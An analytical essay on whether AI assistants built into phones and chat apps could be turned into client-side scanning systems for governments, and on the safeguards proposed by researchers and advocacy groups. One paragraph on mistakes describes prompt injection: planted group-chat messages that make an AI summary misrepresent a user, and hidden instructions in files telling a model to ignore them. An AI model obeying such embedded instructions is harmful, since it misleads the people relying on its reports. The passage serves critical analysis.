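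The arrangement may also protect Meta from lawsuits. The families suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge argue that the company knew or should have known about the danger. In a similar case, Meta would have no record showing what it knew, although a court might still decide that it should have foreseen the harm. Christakis and Swire suggest that regulators, unable to review individual chats, would have to examine how Meta designs its classifiers and refusals. That would be difficult while the models and system prompts remain private.

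Moxie Marlinspike, a founder of Signal, thinks the greater danger is companies monitoring their users. Marlinspike argued that AI safety is building "a machinery of mass surveillance" (Constantin, 2026). Marlinspike runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read, and so has a commercial interest in the argument. But people do tell chatbots about their health and marriages, and *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* warns that someone who does not feel safe may never ask about a worrying symptom.

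Christakis and Swire add that the police have more evidence than ever from other sources, such as location records and cloud backups. That evidence helps more with investigations that have already begun than with a threat that appears only in a private chat. Meta could try to address such threats by letting its classifiers send alerts out of the TEE. Police would then receive some of the warnings that OpenAI can give them now, but Meta could no longer promise that nobody else would learn what a user had written.

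## Whether an assistant supplies what a scanning order needs

Scanning proposals and AI assistants serve different parties, but both depend on software that reads private content. In January 2025 Matthew Green argued on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that scanning laws and AI assistants were going to "end up in the same place".

### Green's argument

In outline, the argument goes like this:

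1. To find most of what governments want to find in private messages, such as new abuse images, grooming or hate speech, software has to understand the content.
2. Governments had not put their scanning plans into practice, partly because such software is hard to build securely and technology companies resisted building it.
3. Companies are now choosing to build general-purpose AI agents that could do this work and much more.
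4. An agent could answer a government's questions whether it runs on the phone or on secure servers.
5. Once a capable agent is on people's phones, therefore, the only question left is who may talk to it.

Green imagines the police asking a phone's agent whether its owner has images that may show child abuse, has written anything hateful in private notes, or might be cheating on their taxes. Officials could call this private, because no officer would read anyone's files and the police would hear only about people who had probably broken the law. The list of questions could grow. One amendment proposed in Britain covered pictures of migrants crossing the Channel in small boats.

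Green correctly predicted what companies would build. Siri AI, Muse and Dots have since appeared, and people use them to search messages and act in other apps.

Green's explanation of why scanning stalled is less convincing, and Green offers it only as part of the story. In the EU, the main obstacles have been Parliament's insistence that scanning require suspicion and a judge's permission, and the Council lawyers' view that general scanning is unlawful. A better model would not remove either obstacle. In Britain, the limits of the technology have mattered more. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that the regulator Ofcom recently dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically, saying it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect child abuse images. Ofcom could therefore reconsider if the models improve.

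Companies may also resist less than they used to. Knodel and colleagues recall that Apple and Facebook won praise in 2016 for refusing to weaken their encryption, when protecting messages was good for business. They worry that companies now have a stronger commercial reason to make private messages available to AI. A company that advertises an assistant that reads your messages will find it awkward to argue that no software should read them. Apple, though, is still fighting the British government over iCloud while selling Siri AI.

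Green's conclusion is too strong. To query everyone's assistant, a government needs a way to send the query and receive the answer, and a way to stop people from switching the assistant off.

### The five parts compared

The table compares the three scanning proposals with the assistants. The EU row describes the Commission's original proposal, since the later drafts are weaker.

| System | Access to plaintext | Target set by someone else | Means of judging content | Report or block | Bar to refusing |
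|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's 2021 photo scanner | Photos on their way to iCloud | Yes, a list of hashes | Recognises copies of known images | Reports after human review | No, users could turn off iCloud Photos |
| EU proposal of 2022 | Messages and files on services under an order | Yes, from the EU Centre | Hashes and classifiers | Reports | Yes |
| Britain's planned filter | Pictures across the whole device | Yes, nudity | Classifier | Blocks, no report | Yes for children; adults must prove their age |
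| Siri AI and Gemini | The screen and content from some apps | No | Language model | No | No |
| ChatGPT's Messages plug-in | Apple Messages, with the user's permission | Possibly, OpenAI's safety rules | Language model and safety classifiers | Possibly, OpenAI can contact the police | No |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Messages the user submits | Only Meta's limits on its chatbot | Language model and classifiers | Can block a chatbot's reply, no report | No |

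AI assistants supply access to messages and the ability to judge their content, but they mostly lack the other three parts: a target to search for, a way to report matches and a requirement that people use them. These are much easier to build. Giving Apple's photo scanner a new target meant finding the images, computing their hashes and getting them onto the list, whereas a language model needs only a sentence describing what to look for. Reporting would take little programming, as it would for Britain's filter. Making the assistant compulsory is mostly a job for lawmakers, although programmers would have to remove the off switch.

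Assistants therefore make a scanning system cheaper to build without making it more lawful or popular. This supports a milder version of Green's argument, in which most of the remaining barriers are law, company policy and public opinion.

A scanner checks everything as it arrives, while most assistants read a message only when the user asks about it. Recall and Siri's search index are closer to a scanner in this respect because they process content before anyone asks a question.

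### One order and three phones

Suppose someone leaks a 12-page government memo and the government orders Apple to report every user who has a copy. How much Apple would have to build depends on the phone.

The operating system on a 2016 iPhone could already read the phone's files, and its search feature could find words in messages and notes. Apple would still have had to build a program that compared every file with the memo, a way to send out the memo's fingerprint, a channel for reports and an update that owners could not avoid. It would also have needed staff to deal with the matches. An ordinary cryptographic hash would have been enough to recognise an exact copy, but the program would have missed a photo of a page or a chat in which someone retyped the important paragraph.

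Apple could still have raised the same objections in court about this phone as it did about Syed Farook's iPhone: that the software did not exist, that writing it would be a heavy burden, and that more demands would follow.

If Apple had launched its 2021 photo scanner, the phone would already have had a list of targets, a matching program and a way to send encrypted reports to Apple's reviewers. But the scanner's fingerprinting method, NeuralHash, recognises pictures by their general appearance, and pages of text look much alike, so Apple would have needed a different method for documents. It would also have had to search files that were not being uploaded to iCloud, and tell its reviewers to report a memo instead of images of child abuse.

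The threshold would have been another obstacle. Someone who photographed all 12 pages would have produced only 12 matches, and Apple could not open any of them until there were 30. Apple would have had to change the cryptography so that a single match was enough.

With this scanner on the phone, Apple could no longer have said that it had no way to compare people's files with a list and report the results. It could still have argued that the scanner covered only photos and that anyone could avoid it by turning off iCloud Photos.

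The third phone is a current iPhone with Siri AI. It has a searchable index of its owner's messages, emails and photos, and a model that could recognise the memo in a photo, a summary or a long quotation. Apple would have to make Siri check new content for the memo whenever it arrived, and keep these checks out of the owner's Siri history. It would then have to send the results and the owner's name to the authorities, and stop the owner from turning Siri off or excluding apps. Signal messages would still not be covered unless Apple also overrode Signal's screenshot block.

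Apple could no longer argue that nobody has software that can find and understand such a document among a person's private messages. It could still argue that Siri is designed to serve the user and has no channel for reporting anyone.

The 2021 scanner was designed to report people, so in that respect a phone with it would come closer to meeting the order than the current phone does. The current phone's assistant is much better at recognising the memo. If a phone had both, Apple could raise few technical objections to the order. British children may soon have phones close to this, with an assistant that understands text and a compulsory filter for pictures, although the filter would not report anything.

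### A car assistance system as a listening device

An American appeals court has already considered whether the government can use an assistance product to spy on a customer. The Register's *Court limits in-car FBI spying* (2003) reports that in 2001 FBI agents in Las Vegas got a court order against a company that provided emergency and roadside help through a system built into cars. To help recover stolen cars, the system could also switch on a dashboard microphone and send the sound over a mobile phone connection. The order made the company secretly turn this feature on in a customer's car.

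The FBI did not have to ask for new software because the company had already built the microphone, the connection and the remote switch for its customers.

The appeals court ruled against the FBI in *The Company v. United States of America* (2003), with Judge Marsha Berzon writing the opinion and Judge Richard Tallman dissenting. It ruled on the narrow ground that the driver could not use the car's communications system to get emergency or roadside help while the FBI was listening. *Auto communications systems permit secret eavesdropping* (2003), a note from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, relays a New York Times report that the decision did not rule out eavesdropping on such systems in general.

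That reasoning would give an AI company little protection. Siri could answer a secret question in the background and still set a timer for its owner, so the question would hardly disrupt the service. The company would need a different argument, for instance that it had no way to send the answer to the police.

The case is a much weaker precedent for an order covering everyone's phone, because the FBI wanted to listen to one car and had gone to a judge first. A court that would let the police use one suspect's assistant might still refuse to let them use millions of people's assistants.

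### Whose interests a feature serves

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, has called Microsoft's Copilot agents a backdoor, according to The Next Web. The security engineer Alec Muffett, who uses such terms more sparingly, argues in *Important Note* that software which checks messages on a phone is not necessarily client-side scanning, even if it uses AI and comes from Meta or Google. Muffett says the important question is whom the software works for, and sorts features into three colours.

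Green features serve the user directly, as a spell-checker does. Amber features serve the company that runs the messaging service, for example by preventing fraud. They must not compromise the privacy of messages, and people who dislike them can move to another service. Red features either compromise that privacy or serve the state, the police or a general cause such as protecting children. Users often cannot avoid red features without arousing suspicion. An amber feature becomes red if the law makes it compulsory.

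Muffett also applies a stricter test of whether the feature leaks even one bit of data to outsiders. Google's scam detection for phone calls passes if everything stays on the phone. So does Meta's nudity warning for teenagers. Apple's 2021 scanner fails because it was designed to report people and served a public cause. Britain's planned filter would keep pictures on the phone but would still be rated red, because it is meant to protect children, who could not refuse it.

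By this standard, Siri AI is green when it answers its owner on the phone. ChatGPT's plug-in is harder to classify because finding a birthday serves the user, but OpenAI's safety checks serve OpenAI and the public. If a court ruled that AI companies had to warn the police about dangerous users, those checks would become red even if the software stayed the same.

Some campaigners argue that since phones already scan messages, privacy is already gone and the results might as well go to the police. One child-safety advocate argued this way about WhatsApp's warnings for suspicious links, which the app produces by matching simple patterns on the phone. Muffett is careful with words because calling every helpful AI feature a scanner makes that argument easier to believe.

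This is a good reason not to call Siri AI a scanner, but the classification covers only what a feature does today, not how much work it would take to turn a green feature red. Muffett accepts that governments could later demand reports from a green feature, and wants people to watch for such demands and resist them. Whittaker is more worried about how little work it would take to meet them.

The other weakness of asking whom the software serves is that it can overlook the other people in the conversation. *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen* (Reuter, 2026) gives the example of an Uncle Dieter who has an AI assistant summarise the family's encrypted group chat. The summary serves Dieter, but producing it may send his relatives' messages to a company they did not choose. The leak test detects this, but asking whom the software serves does so only if the question covers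 the whole family.

### Why silence also tells the government something

Balsa and Shvartzshnaider (2023), in *When PETs misbehave*, use a different theory, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, to explain what is wrong with scanning. Under this theory, privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the norms of its setting. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss test results with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Whether a transfer fits depends on who sends the information, who receives it, what it is about and under what conditions it moves.

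By this measure, client-side scanning breaks a norm because it removes the need for the warrant that police normally must have to listen to a private conversation. Police also learn something about a user when the scanner reports nothing, so they get information about every user even though most messages are not forwarded to them.

This answers the claim that the police would learn nothing about innocent people. Take the leaked memo again, and suppose the police think there is an even chance that a certain journalist has it. The assistant would find the memo on 90% of the phones that contained it, and never raises a false alarm. If the journalist's phone stays silent, the chance that it contains the memo falls to

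(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09, or 9%

The police have learned a great deal about the journalist, who did nothing to trigger a report, and no judge has looked at the case. The absence of a report would reveal very little about an ordinary person whom nobody suspected.

The same analysis is less critical of assistants, as long as they answer only the user. A woman who texts her brother expects him to read the message, and perhaps to search for it later. An assistant on his phone that helps him do so arguably respects that expectation. Sending the text to an AI company adds a recipient she did not expect, and letting the police query the assistant adds another, who gains access without a warrant.

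Balsa and Shvartzshnaider call scanning only a prima facie violation, meaning that it looks wrong until someone justifies it. Contextual integrity favours existing norms, which can be bad, so they would then ask who gains and loses, which moral and political values are at stake, and whether the change serves the purposes of the setting. A supporter of scanning could argue that protecting children justifies an exception to the warrant, but an exception for finding a leaked memo seems harder to justify.

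### Objections to the comparison

Phones have indexed photos and text for years without reporting their owners to the police, although governments could have demanded searches of those indexes. This suggests that access to readable content is not enough to lead to scanning orders, and that companies' resistance and public opinion count for a lot. But an assistant can answer questions about what people meant, while an ordinary index finds only words or the kinds of object its designers trained it to recognise. To find a conspiracy with an index, the police would have to guess which words the conspirators used.

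Another objection is that people can turn assistants off, but many never will, especially when a company turns them on by default. Knodel and colleagues note that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, was off by default at launch and on by default a few updates later. People who want to limit access may struggle with the settings. Even EFF, whose staff study this kind of technology professionally, complained of "documentation rabbit holes" that still did not explain clearly what the assistants did with messages.

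Even so, the off switch is a serious obstacle to using today's assistants for surveillance. Anyone with something to hide could turn the assistant off, so a government would have to get rid of the switch. That would be hard to do quietly, because millions of people would notice the missing setting. A company could keep the switch and make it do nothing, but it would then be lying to its customers, and researchers might find out.

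Coverage is also uneven. Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, and Apple does not offer it in China. It is also unavailable on iPhones in the EU, so the EU could not currently use it to carry out a detection order on them. As of late November, Siri AI did not work in Chinese and Gemini's automatic screen reading worked only in English, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*. An order to report everyone with the memo would miss many people, but it would still search more phones than the police could ever seize. Gaps in language and hardware also tend to shrink as companies sell new phones.

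The cost of running the models used to be a stronger objection. Green pointed out that even expensive iPhones usually process photos while charging at night, to save the battery, and that cheap phones can do much less. Text requires less work than one might expect, though. Suppose someone has 50,000 messages of 20 words each, and that the phone's model reads 300 words a second. Reading them all would take

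(50,000 × 20) / 300 ≈ 3,300 seconds

or a little under an hour, which is less than one night's charging. After that, the phone would have to read only new messages. The government would not even have to pay for the electricity.

Mistakes are a bigger problem than cost. A model looking for an exact memo might make few, but one looking for "hate speech" among millions of innocent people would raise many false alarms, as would the detectors in the EU proposal. People could also trick the model. Knodel and colleagues describe a group chat in which Eve writes messages that make an AI summary misrepresent what Bob said. If the police were reading the model's answers, Eve could get Bob reported. If Bob did have something to hide, he could put instructions in his own files telling the model to ignore them. Matching files against a list of hashes has its own weaknesses, but it doesn't involve following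 instructions in those files.

These errors make assistants poor at producing evidence. A government that only wants a list of people to investigate may use assistants anyway, especially if it cares little about bothering innocent people.

### The law that would still be needed

In most democracies a government would probably need new powers before it could query everyone's assistant. Britain's Online Safety Act gives Ofcom no power over devices. Martin reports that section 121 lets Ofcom order a company to use approved software to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. But the accuracy standards for such software came into force only in September, and Ofcom has not announced that any product meets them.

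A messaging company with an AI assistant might one day find a scanning order easier to obey because it already had a suitable model. The model would first need approval. The power to issue such orders would not cover a leaked memo.

In the United States, the Constitution is a further obstacle. An order to report everyone who has a document resembles a "reverse" warrant, in which police start with a place or a search term and ask a company who was there or who typed it. Stanford CIS (2025) argues that these warrants are inherently overbroad because police have no suspect and seek information about everyone who fits the description.

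The Supreme Court considered a warrant of this kind in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, the police obtained location data from Google to find out whose phones had been nearby. On 29 June 2026 the court held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, so the police needed a valid warrant. It left the lower courts to decide whether the police's warrant was specific enough, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* explains. A warrant for every phone in the country should be much harder to justify than one for the phones near a single building.

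The strongest of these objections is that governments would need a new law, which would give the public a chance to refuse. But governments may already have some of the powers they need, and they do not always use them openly, as Britain's secret notice to Apple shows. A law also restrains only a government that obeys it, and Apple and Google sell phones in countries with far weaker courts.

### What governments have asked for so far

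No government appears to have publicly proposed putting its own questions to the assistants on people's phones. Police currently want AI companies to provide records of what suspects typed. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes cases of arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism in which American investigators sought or used such records. In an arson case connected with the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, prosecutors cited the defendant's question to ChatGPT about whether someone is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire.

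According to Stanford CIS (2026), the FBI has also obtained a warrant requiring xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, to hand over a known suspect's data. These are ordinary searches of one person's stored data.

An officer with a warrant and an unlocked phone could go slightly further and ask the phone's assistant whether the owner had ever discussed buying a gun. That would be quicker than reading years of messages, but it would raise questions about whether the warrant covered everything the assistant read to find the answer. It would still affect only one suspect, as a search of the phone already does.

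Governments have begun to tell companies what assistants must be able to do, though to promote competition. Android Authority's *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (2026) reports that in July the European Commission ordered Google, under the Digital Markets Act, to open Android to rival AI assistants, which will be able to act in other apps for their users. Apple says the Commission's reading of the Act would force it to let any assistant read and send messages, open files and make purchases.

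Apple says in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that it offered to introduce an intermediary between rival assistants and the phone over 18 months. The Commission refused. Apple has a commercial interest in keeping rivals out, so its account deserves some caution. The Commission wants to give users a choice of assistant and has not asked for access for itself.

Still, these orders would increase the number of companies whose software can read a person's messages. A government that wanted to query an assistant would no longer need to persuade Apple or Google. It could press the developer least able to resist, although it would reach only the people who had chosen that developer's assistant.

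## Safeguards that have been proposed

Most safeguards proposed by researchers and campaigners would block assistants from reading encrypted messages or keep the messages on the phone. Few would stop a government from asking its own questions of an assistant that people already use.

### Four recommendations for encrypted services

Knodel and colleagues published their recommendations in 2024 and revised them in March 2025. They use "content" to mean a message or anything derived from it, such as a summary.

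1. Training. Training a shared AI model, meaning one that other people also use, on end-to-end encrypted content is incompatible with end-to-end encryption.
2. Processing. An AI feature that processes encrypted content may be compatible with it, but only under certain conditions. Developers should process the content on the user's own device where possible. If the model runs elsewhere, no third party may be able to see or use the content without breaking encryption, and the content may serve only that user's requests.
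3. Disclosure. A messaging company should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party uses content from any conversation by default.
4. Consent. AI features should generally be off until the user opts in. Companies also have to consider how much each choice covers, how easy it is to make, what the rest of a group wants, and how consent changes over time.

The rule on training exists because a model can repeat what it has learned. Knodel and colleagues compare a trained model to a bundle of the messages that went into it, so anyone who can question the model gets answers that depend on other people's messages. Developers can reduce the leak with differential privacy, which adds randomness to the training so that no single message changes the result much. For any possible result,

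P(result with the message) ≤ eᵏ × P(result without it)

where k is the privacy loss that the developer accepts. If k is 1, Alice's message can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. De Alfaro and colleagues consider this insufficient for encrypted messages, because encryption is supposed to protect them completely. Only k = 0 would leak nothing, and the model would then learn nothing from the messages.

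The rule on processing matters more for government access. If the model runs on the phone, the company has no copy of the messages to hand over, but software on the phone can still read and assess the decrypted text. A scanning system also needs someone other than the user to decide what it looks for. The condition that content may be used only for the user's requests would prevent this, because a question from the police is not a request from the user. Knodel and colleagues apply that condition to models that run off the device. Their definition of content has a similar effect for a model on the phone, since even a yes or no sent to the police would reveal something derived from a message.

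Fully homomorphic encryption is the only cryptographic tool that might meet the conditions for processing messages on a server, but it is still impractical. Knodel and colleagues therefore argue that companies that use trusted execution environments, as Meta and Apple do, should not call the result end-to-end encrypted.

De Alfaro and colleagues propose a disclosure rule that a company would break if it advertised encryption "for all messages" and added an exception for AI in a footnote. Applying the rule to WhatsApp, they think the company should not promise "simple, reliable, private messaging" while a user can call up Meta's chatbot by accident.

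American consumer protection law gives some force to the recommendation that companies disclose scanning. Zoom had to settle with the Federal Trade Commission after advertising end-to-end encryption that did not protect all its video calls. But disclosure leaves the scanning system in place, and a government can forbid a company to disclose, as Britain did when it gave Apple a secret notice.

Knodel and colleagues want apps to ask for consent separately for each AI feature, renew it periodically, and make it as easy to withdraw as to give. The default matters because most people don't change their settings. Suppose one person in ten does. The chance that neither person in a two-person chat has the assistant on is then 0.9² = 81% if it is off by default, but 0.1² = 1% if it is on by default.

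Apple's AI features met some of these standards when Knodel and colleagues assessed them in early 2025. The features that ran on the phone failed only the consent standard, because Apple had begun turning them on by default. The ChatGPT extension was off by default, but OpenAI could train on requests from people who had signed in to their accounts. Siri AI, which came later, does better on consent. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* describes it as opt-in.

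A conference abstract by Knodel and colleagues gives the same four recommendations, but its second covers only "inference" (answering queries), while the paper's also covers training.

All four are advice to companies, and a company can ignore them or change its mind. A law that required scanning would override them.

### Opt-outs for developers and users

Signal wants developers to be able to keep assistants out of their apps. In May 2025, when it blocked Recall, jlund called on operating system companies to give developers the tools to do this. In November 2026, Whittaker called on Apple, Google and Microsoft to offer an easy, well-documented opt-out that covers screen reading, files, notifications and programming interfaces, without making apps give up useful functions to use it. Whittaker also wanted the companies to document what their agents read and how they process it.

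Letting apps opt out would remove an assistant's access to plaintext in the apps that did so. Signal's screenshot blocking already does this in part, but it also stops users from taking screenshots, and it does not protect files. Documenting what an assistant reads would help outsiders notice when it began to read more, but would not remove its access.

Whittaker does not accept confidential computing (techniques such as trusted execution environments) as a substitute. She objects that the operating system company would still decide how much privacy people got. The same objection applies to the opt-out, because Apple, Google and Microsoft would have to enforce it and could withdraw it. A government could also order them to ignore it.

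None of the three companies has adopted Signal's proposal, but Whittaker is "cautiously optimistic" about talks with Google and Apple. She also wants protection against agents from other companies, such as Muse. That would require the operating system to apply the opt-out even when a user had granted accessibility permissions or access to the whole disk.

EFF has focused on user control, arguing that an assistant in the operating system should have access to encrypted conversations only if the user opts in. Through its Encrypt It Already campaign, it asked Apple and Google for a permission that users could set for each app. In the original request, which Klosowski quotes, EFF accepted that users might miss out on some features.

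Apple's Excluded Apps list largely meets that request. Someone who excludes Apple's Messages app can no longer ask Siri to read a text aloud or reply to it, which could inconvenience a driver. The list falls short of EFF's standard for encrypted chats because Siri can read an app until the user excludes it. Google's switches for notifications and screen reading still apply to all apps at once.

EFF also wants Apple to let people use only the AI features that run on the device, as Samsung has done with Galaxy AI, according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2*. This would suit people who want an assistant that sends nothing to a server. It would offer less protection against a scanning order, since the model would still be on the phone.

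In March, the American digital rights group Fight for the Future (2026) began a letter campaign that goes further than Signal or EFF. The letter, *AI SNITCHES*, is addressed to Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and calls for a block that developers could set and users could not override, a single switch that would shut every agent out of a device, and a rule that agents must announce themselves in a chat.

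If users can override a developer's block, it gives little protection to the other people in a chat, who cannot change those users' settings. But if nobody can override it, a blind person could lose the assistant that reads messages aloud. A fixed block with an exception for screen readers that work entirely on the device would protect both groups better, although the operating system company would have to decide which programs qualified.

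### Consent from the other people in a chat

WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy already lets one person in a chat limit what other members' AI features can do. It also stops everyone from exporting the chat or automatically downloading its media. WhatsApp's *Introducing Advanced Chat Privacy* (2025) suggests it for groups whose members do not all know each other well, such as health support groups.

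Advanced Chat Privacy removes Meta's access to plaintext only as long as everyone in the chat cooperates. In a chat between two people, neither can lock the setting, so either can turn it off, and the other sees only a notice. EFF points out that people can still take screenshots. The setting covers only Meta's own features, so an assistant in the operating system could presumably read the screen too.

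The setting is also off by default. Meta AI receives messages only when someone in the chat uses it. EFF corrected a viral post that claimed Meta AI could read any chat with the setting off.

Fight for the Future wants a stronger safeguard, in which any participant could ban all agents from a private conversation and the ban would be on by default. An agent would need everyone's consent before it sent a chat to a server. This would protect people in the chat who did not choose another participant's assistant.

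It would also make assistants much less useful in groups. Suppose that each of ten people would agree with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The chance that all ten agree is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11%

One person who never answered the consent request would block a summary. An assistant could leave out the messages of those who refused, but a summary of only part of an argument may be worse than none. Fight for the Future proposes requiring everyone's consent only when messages leave the device, which is a sensible limit. Dieter could still use a small model on his own phone without the others' consent.

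### Short retention and public logs

Companies can also limit their own ability to use messages. Fight for the Future wants them to process only the data needed for a request and to let people delete anything an assistant has collected about them.

One proposed safeguard is short retention, which means deleting users' requests soon after answering them. If someone makes five requests a day and the company keeps each one for 30 days, it will have about 150 on its servers at a time. If it keeps them indefinitely, it will have 3,650 after two years. Apple has adopted the strictest form of short retention for Siri AI, promising that Private Cloud Compute stores nothing after answering a request.

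Short retention periods limit how much past data a reporting channel can pass on. A court can defeat this safeguard by ordering a company to preserve data it would have deleted, as happened to OpenAI. Such an order is less effective against a company that never saves the data. Retention rules do not protect against an order to copy future messages, and they do not cover histories stored on the user's own devices.

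A public log of software versions would guard against secret changes. Meta and Apple already use remote attestation, in which a phone checks that a server is running publicly logged software, and Fight for the Future wants independent researchers to continually audit all agents. A regulator could require these practices for any assistant that reads private messages. The company would have to log every version before a device accepted it, so it could not secretly give one suspect a different version from everyone else's.

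Such a rule would have to cover models and their standing instructions as well as programs, because one new sentence in the instructions is enough to give a language model a new target. Meta's log shows that the instructions have changed but omits their text, so outsiders could not tell a correction from an order to search for protesters. Companies might object that publishing the instructions would help people get around safety rules. They could show the instructions to independent auditors instead, but the public would then have to trust the auditors.

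A log does not remove any of the five parts, and it cannot stop a government that acts openly. A government with power over both the company and the log keeper might still hide a change, but it would need more people to cooperate than if it gave a secret order to one company.

### Warrants and published orders

Requiring a judge to approve each search would not limit what an assistant can do, but the police would have to choose a suspect first. The European Parliament wants to require a judge's approval for searches of unencrypted messages. OpenAI's rules already require American police to get a warrant for the content of a ChatGPT conversation. Fight for the Future would go further and exempt the data an agent holds from subpoenas.

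Even with a warrant requirement, OpenAI can disclose data in an emergency or refer a user to the police on its own initiative, and some American surveillance powers do not require individual warrants.

Requiring a judge's order has a weakness specific to assistants. If a judge could order Apple to make one suspect's Siri answer questions from the police, Apple would first have to build that function. It would then exist for every phone with the same software, as Apple feared when the FBI wanted help with Syed Farook's iPhone. A safer rule would let the police obtain records that already exist but not make a company add a new function to an assistant, even for one person. Under this rule, the police could not question a dangerous suspect's assistant remotely, though they could still seize the phone.

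Publishing government orders would let people object to them or stop using a product. In Britain, the tribunal confirmed the notice to Apple about 22 months after the government reportedly served it, and only because the matter had gone to court. The ban on revealing notices still applies to other companies.

A law could require the government to publish, within a fixed time, the existence and general effect of any order that changes a product used by millions. Governments have a good reason to keep a suspect's name secret, but that reason is much weaker for these orders. Publication would make it harder to add any part of a scanning system without a public debate, though it would not remove the parts already there.

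### A legal privilege for conversations with AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for an "AI privilege" because people confide in chatbots much as they do in doctors, lawyers and therapists. A privilege lets someone refuse to disclose a conversation even when a court would otherwise order them to. *AI Privilege*, from the think tank International Center for Law & Economics, explains that ordinary chats with an AI generally have no such protection in the United States.

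In *United States v. Heppner*, FBI agents seized devices in Dallas and found 31 documents that the defendant had generated with Claude to prepare for meetings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026). Judge Jed Rakoff ruled on 13 February 2026 that the exchanges were not privileged. One reason was that an AI tool has no licence to practise law, according to the law firm Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026). Rakoff also refused to protect the exchanges as preparation for a lawsuit. In two other cases, *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, courts did protect AI-assisted preparation by people who were representing themselves.

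Critics of Altman's proposal reply that a privilege normally protects a professional relationship that carries its own duties. A therapist has to keep a patient's secrets, whereas an AI company may reserve the right to use chats for training or advertising. It would be odd if a court could not see a conversation that the company could study for profit. The International Center for Law & Economics suggests that a credible privilege might apply only where the company cannot read the chats or the law forbids it to.

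Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a privilege covered every conversation or only those about matters such as law and health. They would need exceptions for fraud and imminent threats, and a way to stop people from running ordinary documents through a chatbot just to hide them.

A privilege would limit reporting by removing one legal way to obtain a conversation. A company could still warn the police voluntarily unless the law added a duty of confidentiality. The privilege might not protect friends whose messages the assistant had read, because it would presumably belong to the user, who could waive it. The friends' original messages would also still be on the phone.

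The International Center for Law & Economics considers technical limits a more immediate protection, since a company generally cannot hand over what it cannot read. That is true of data on the company's servers, but such limits would not have helped the defendant in *Heppner*, whose documents the FBI found on seized devices. The think tank also acknowledges that a company could later weaken voluntary safeguards, perhaps under government pressure.

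### The cost to child protection

Several of these safeguards would make it harder to protect children. A complete opt-out from AI access would block both helpful and intrusive software. If every encrypted app opted out, the language model that Levy and Robinson suggested for warning children about grooming could not read many of the conversations where a warning might help.

Developers could allow an exception for features that keep everything on the device and alert only its user. The child would keep most of the protection, and nobody would receive a report. But the phone would still contain a model that reads private messages and looks for something the user did not ask about. Anyone who wants the warnings has to accept the risk that the model could be changed to report what it finds, and rely on logs and laws to prevent that.

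Limits on servers have a different drawback. If OpenAI could not read its users' chats, its staff could not have flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. If nobody could subpoena an agent's data, the police might be unable to get evidence from a kidnapper's AI assistant even with strong grounds for suspicion. It is therefore hard to defend putting data beyond the reach of any court. A warrant requirement with a narrow exception for emergencies would protect most people nearly as well.

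### Gaps in the proposals

No one appears to have asked companies to rule out an interface that lets outsiders query an assistant. Two proposals come close. Knodel and colleagues say encrypted content should be used only to fulfill the user's own requests, and Fight for the Future demands that only the user be able to access an agent's data. Neither describes how an operating system would enforce these restrictions.

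One design would accept questions only from someone who had unlocked the device or from an app the user had approved, and would show the answer only on that device or in that app. This would remove search targets set by outsiders and the channel for reporting results to them. The company could still add an interface for outsiders later, but it would have to write new software. A log could expose that change, and the company could contest an order to make it in court. The design would suit Siri better than agents such as Dots, which act without waiting for a request and send messages as part of their normal function.

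A legal ban on compelled repurposing is also missing. The nearest proposal in Europe came from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. As Knodel and colleagues recount, the Board recommended that exceptions to the confidentiality of communications should not lead to systematic monitoring of content or let anyone circumvent encryption. The recommendation concerned a planned ePrivacy Regulation, which the Commission withdrew in February 2025. In the United States, Orenstein's refusal to make Apple unlock a phone rested on an old statute, and Congress could pass a new one that allows such orders.

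A law could forbid governments from making a company search for anything the user had not asked an assistant to find, report the results, or remove the off switch. These are the three parts of client-side scanning that most assistants lack. The law would not bind other countries where the company sells phones. A later parliament could repeal it, but would have to do so in public before the government could use people's assistants to search their messages.

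People whose messages end up in someone else's chat have the least protection. Fight for the Future wants anyone affected by an agent to be able to find out what it reads, why, and how long the data is kept. That would help them before the police became involved, but none of the proposals would require a company to tell them it had given their messages to the police, or give them a right to challenge the warrant.
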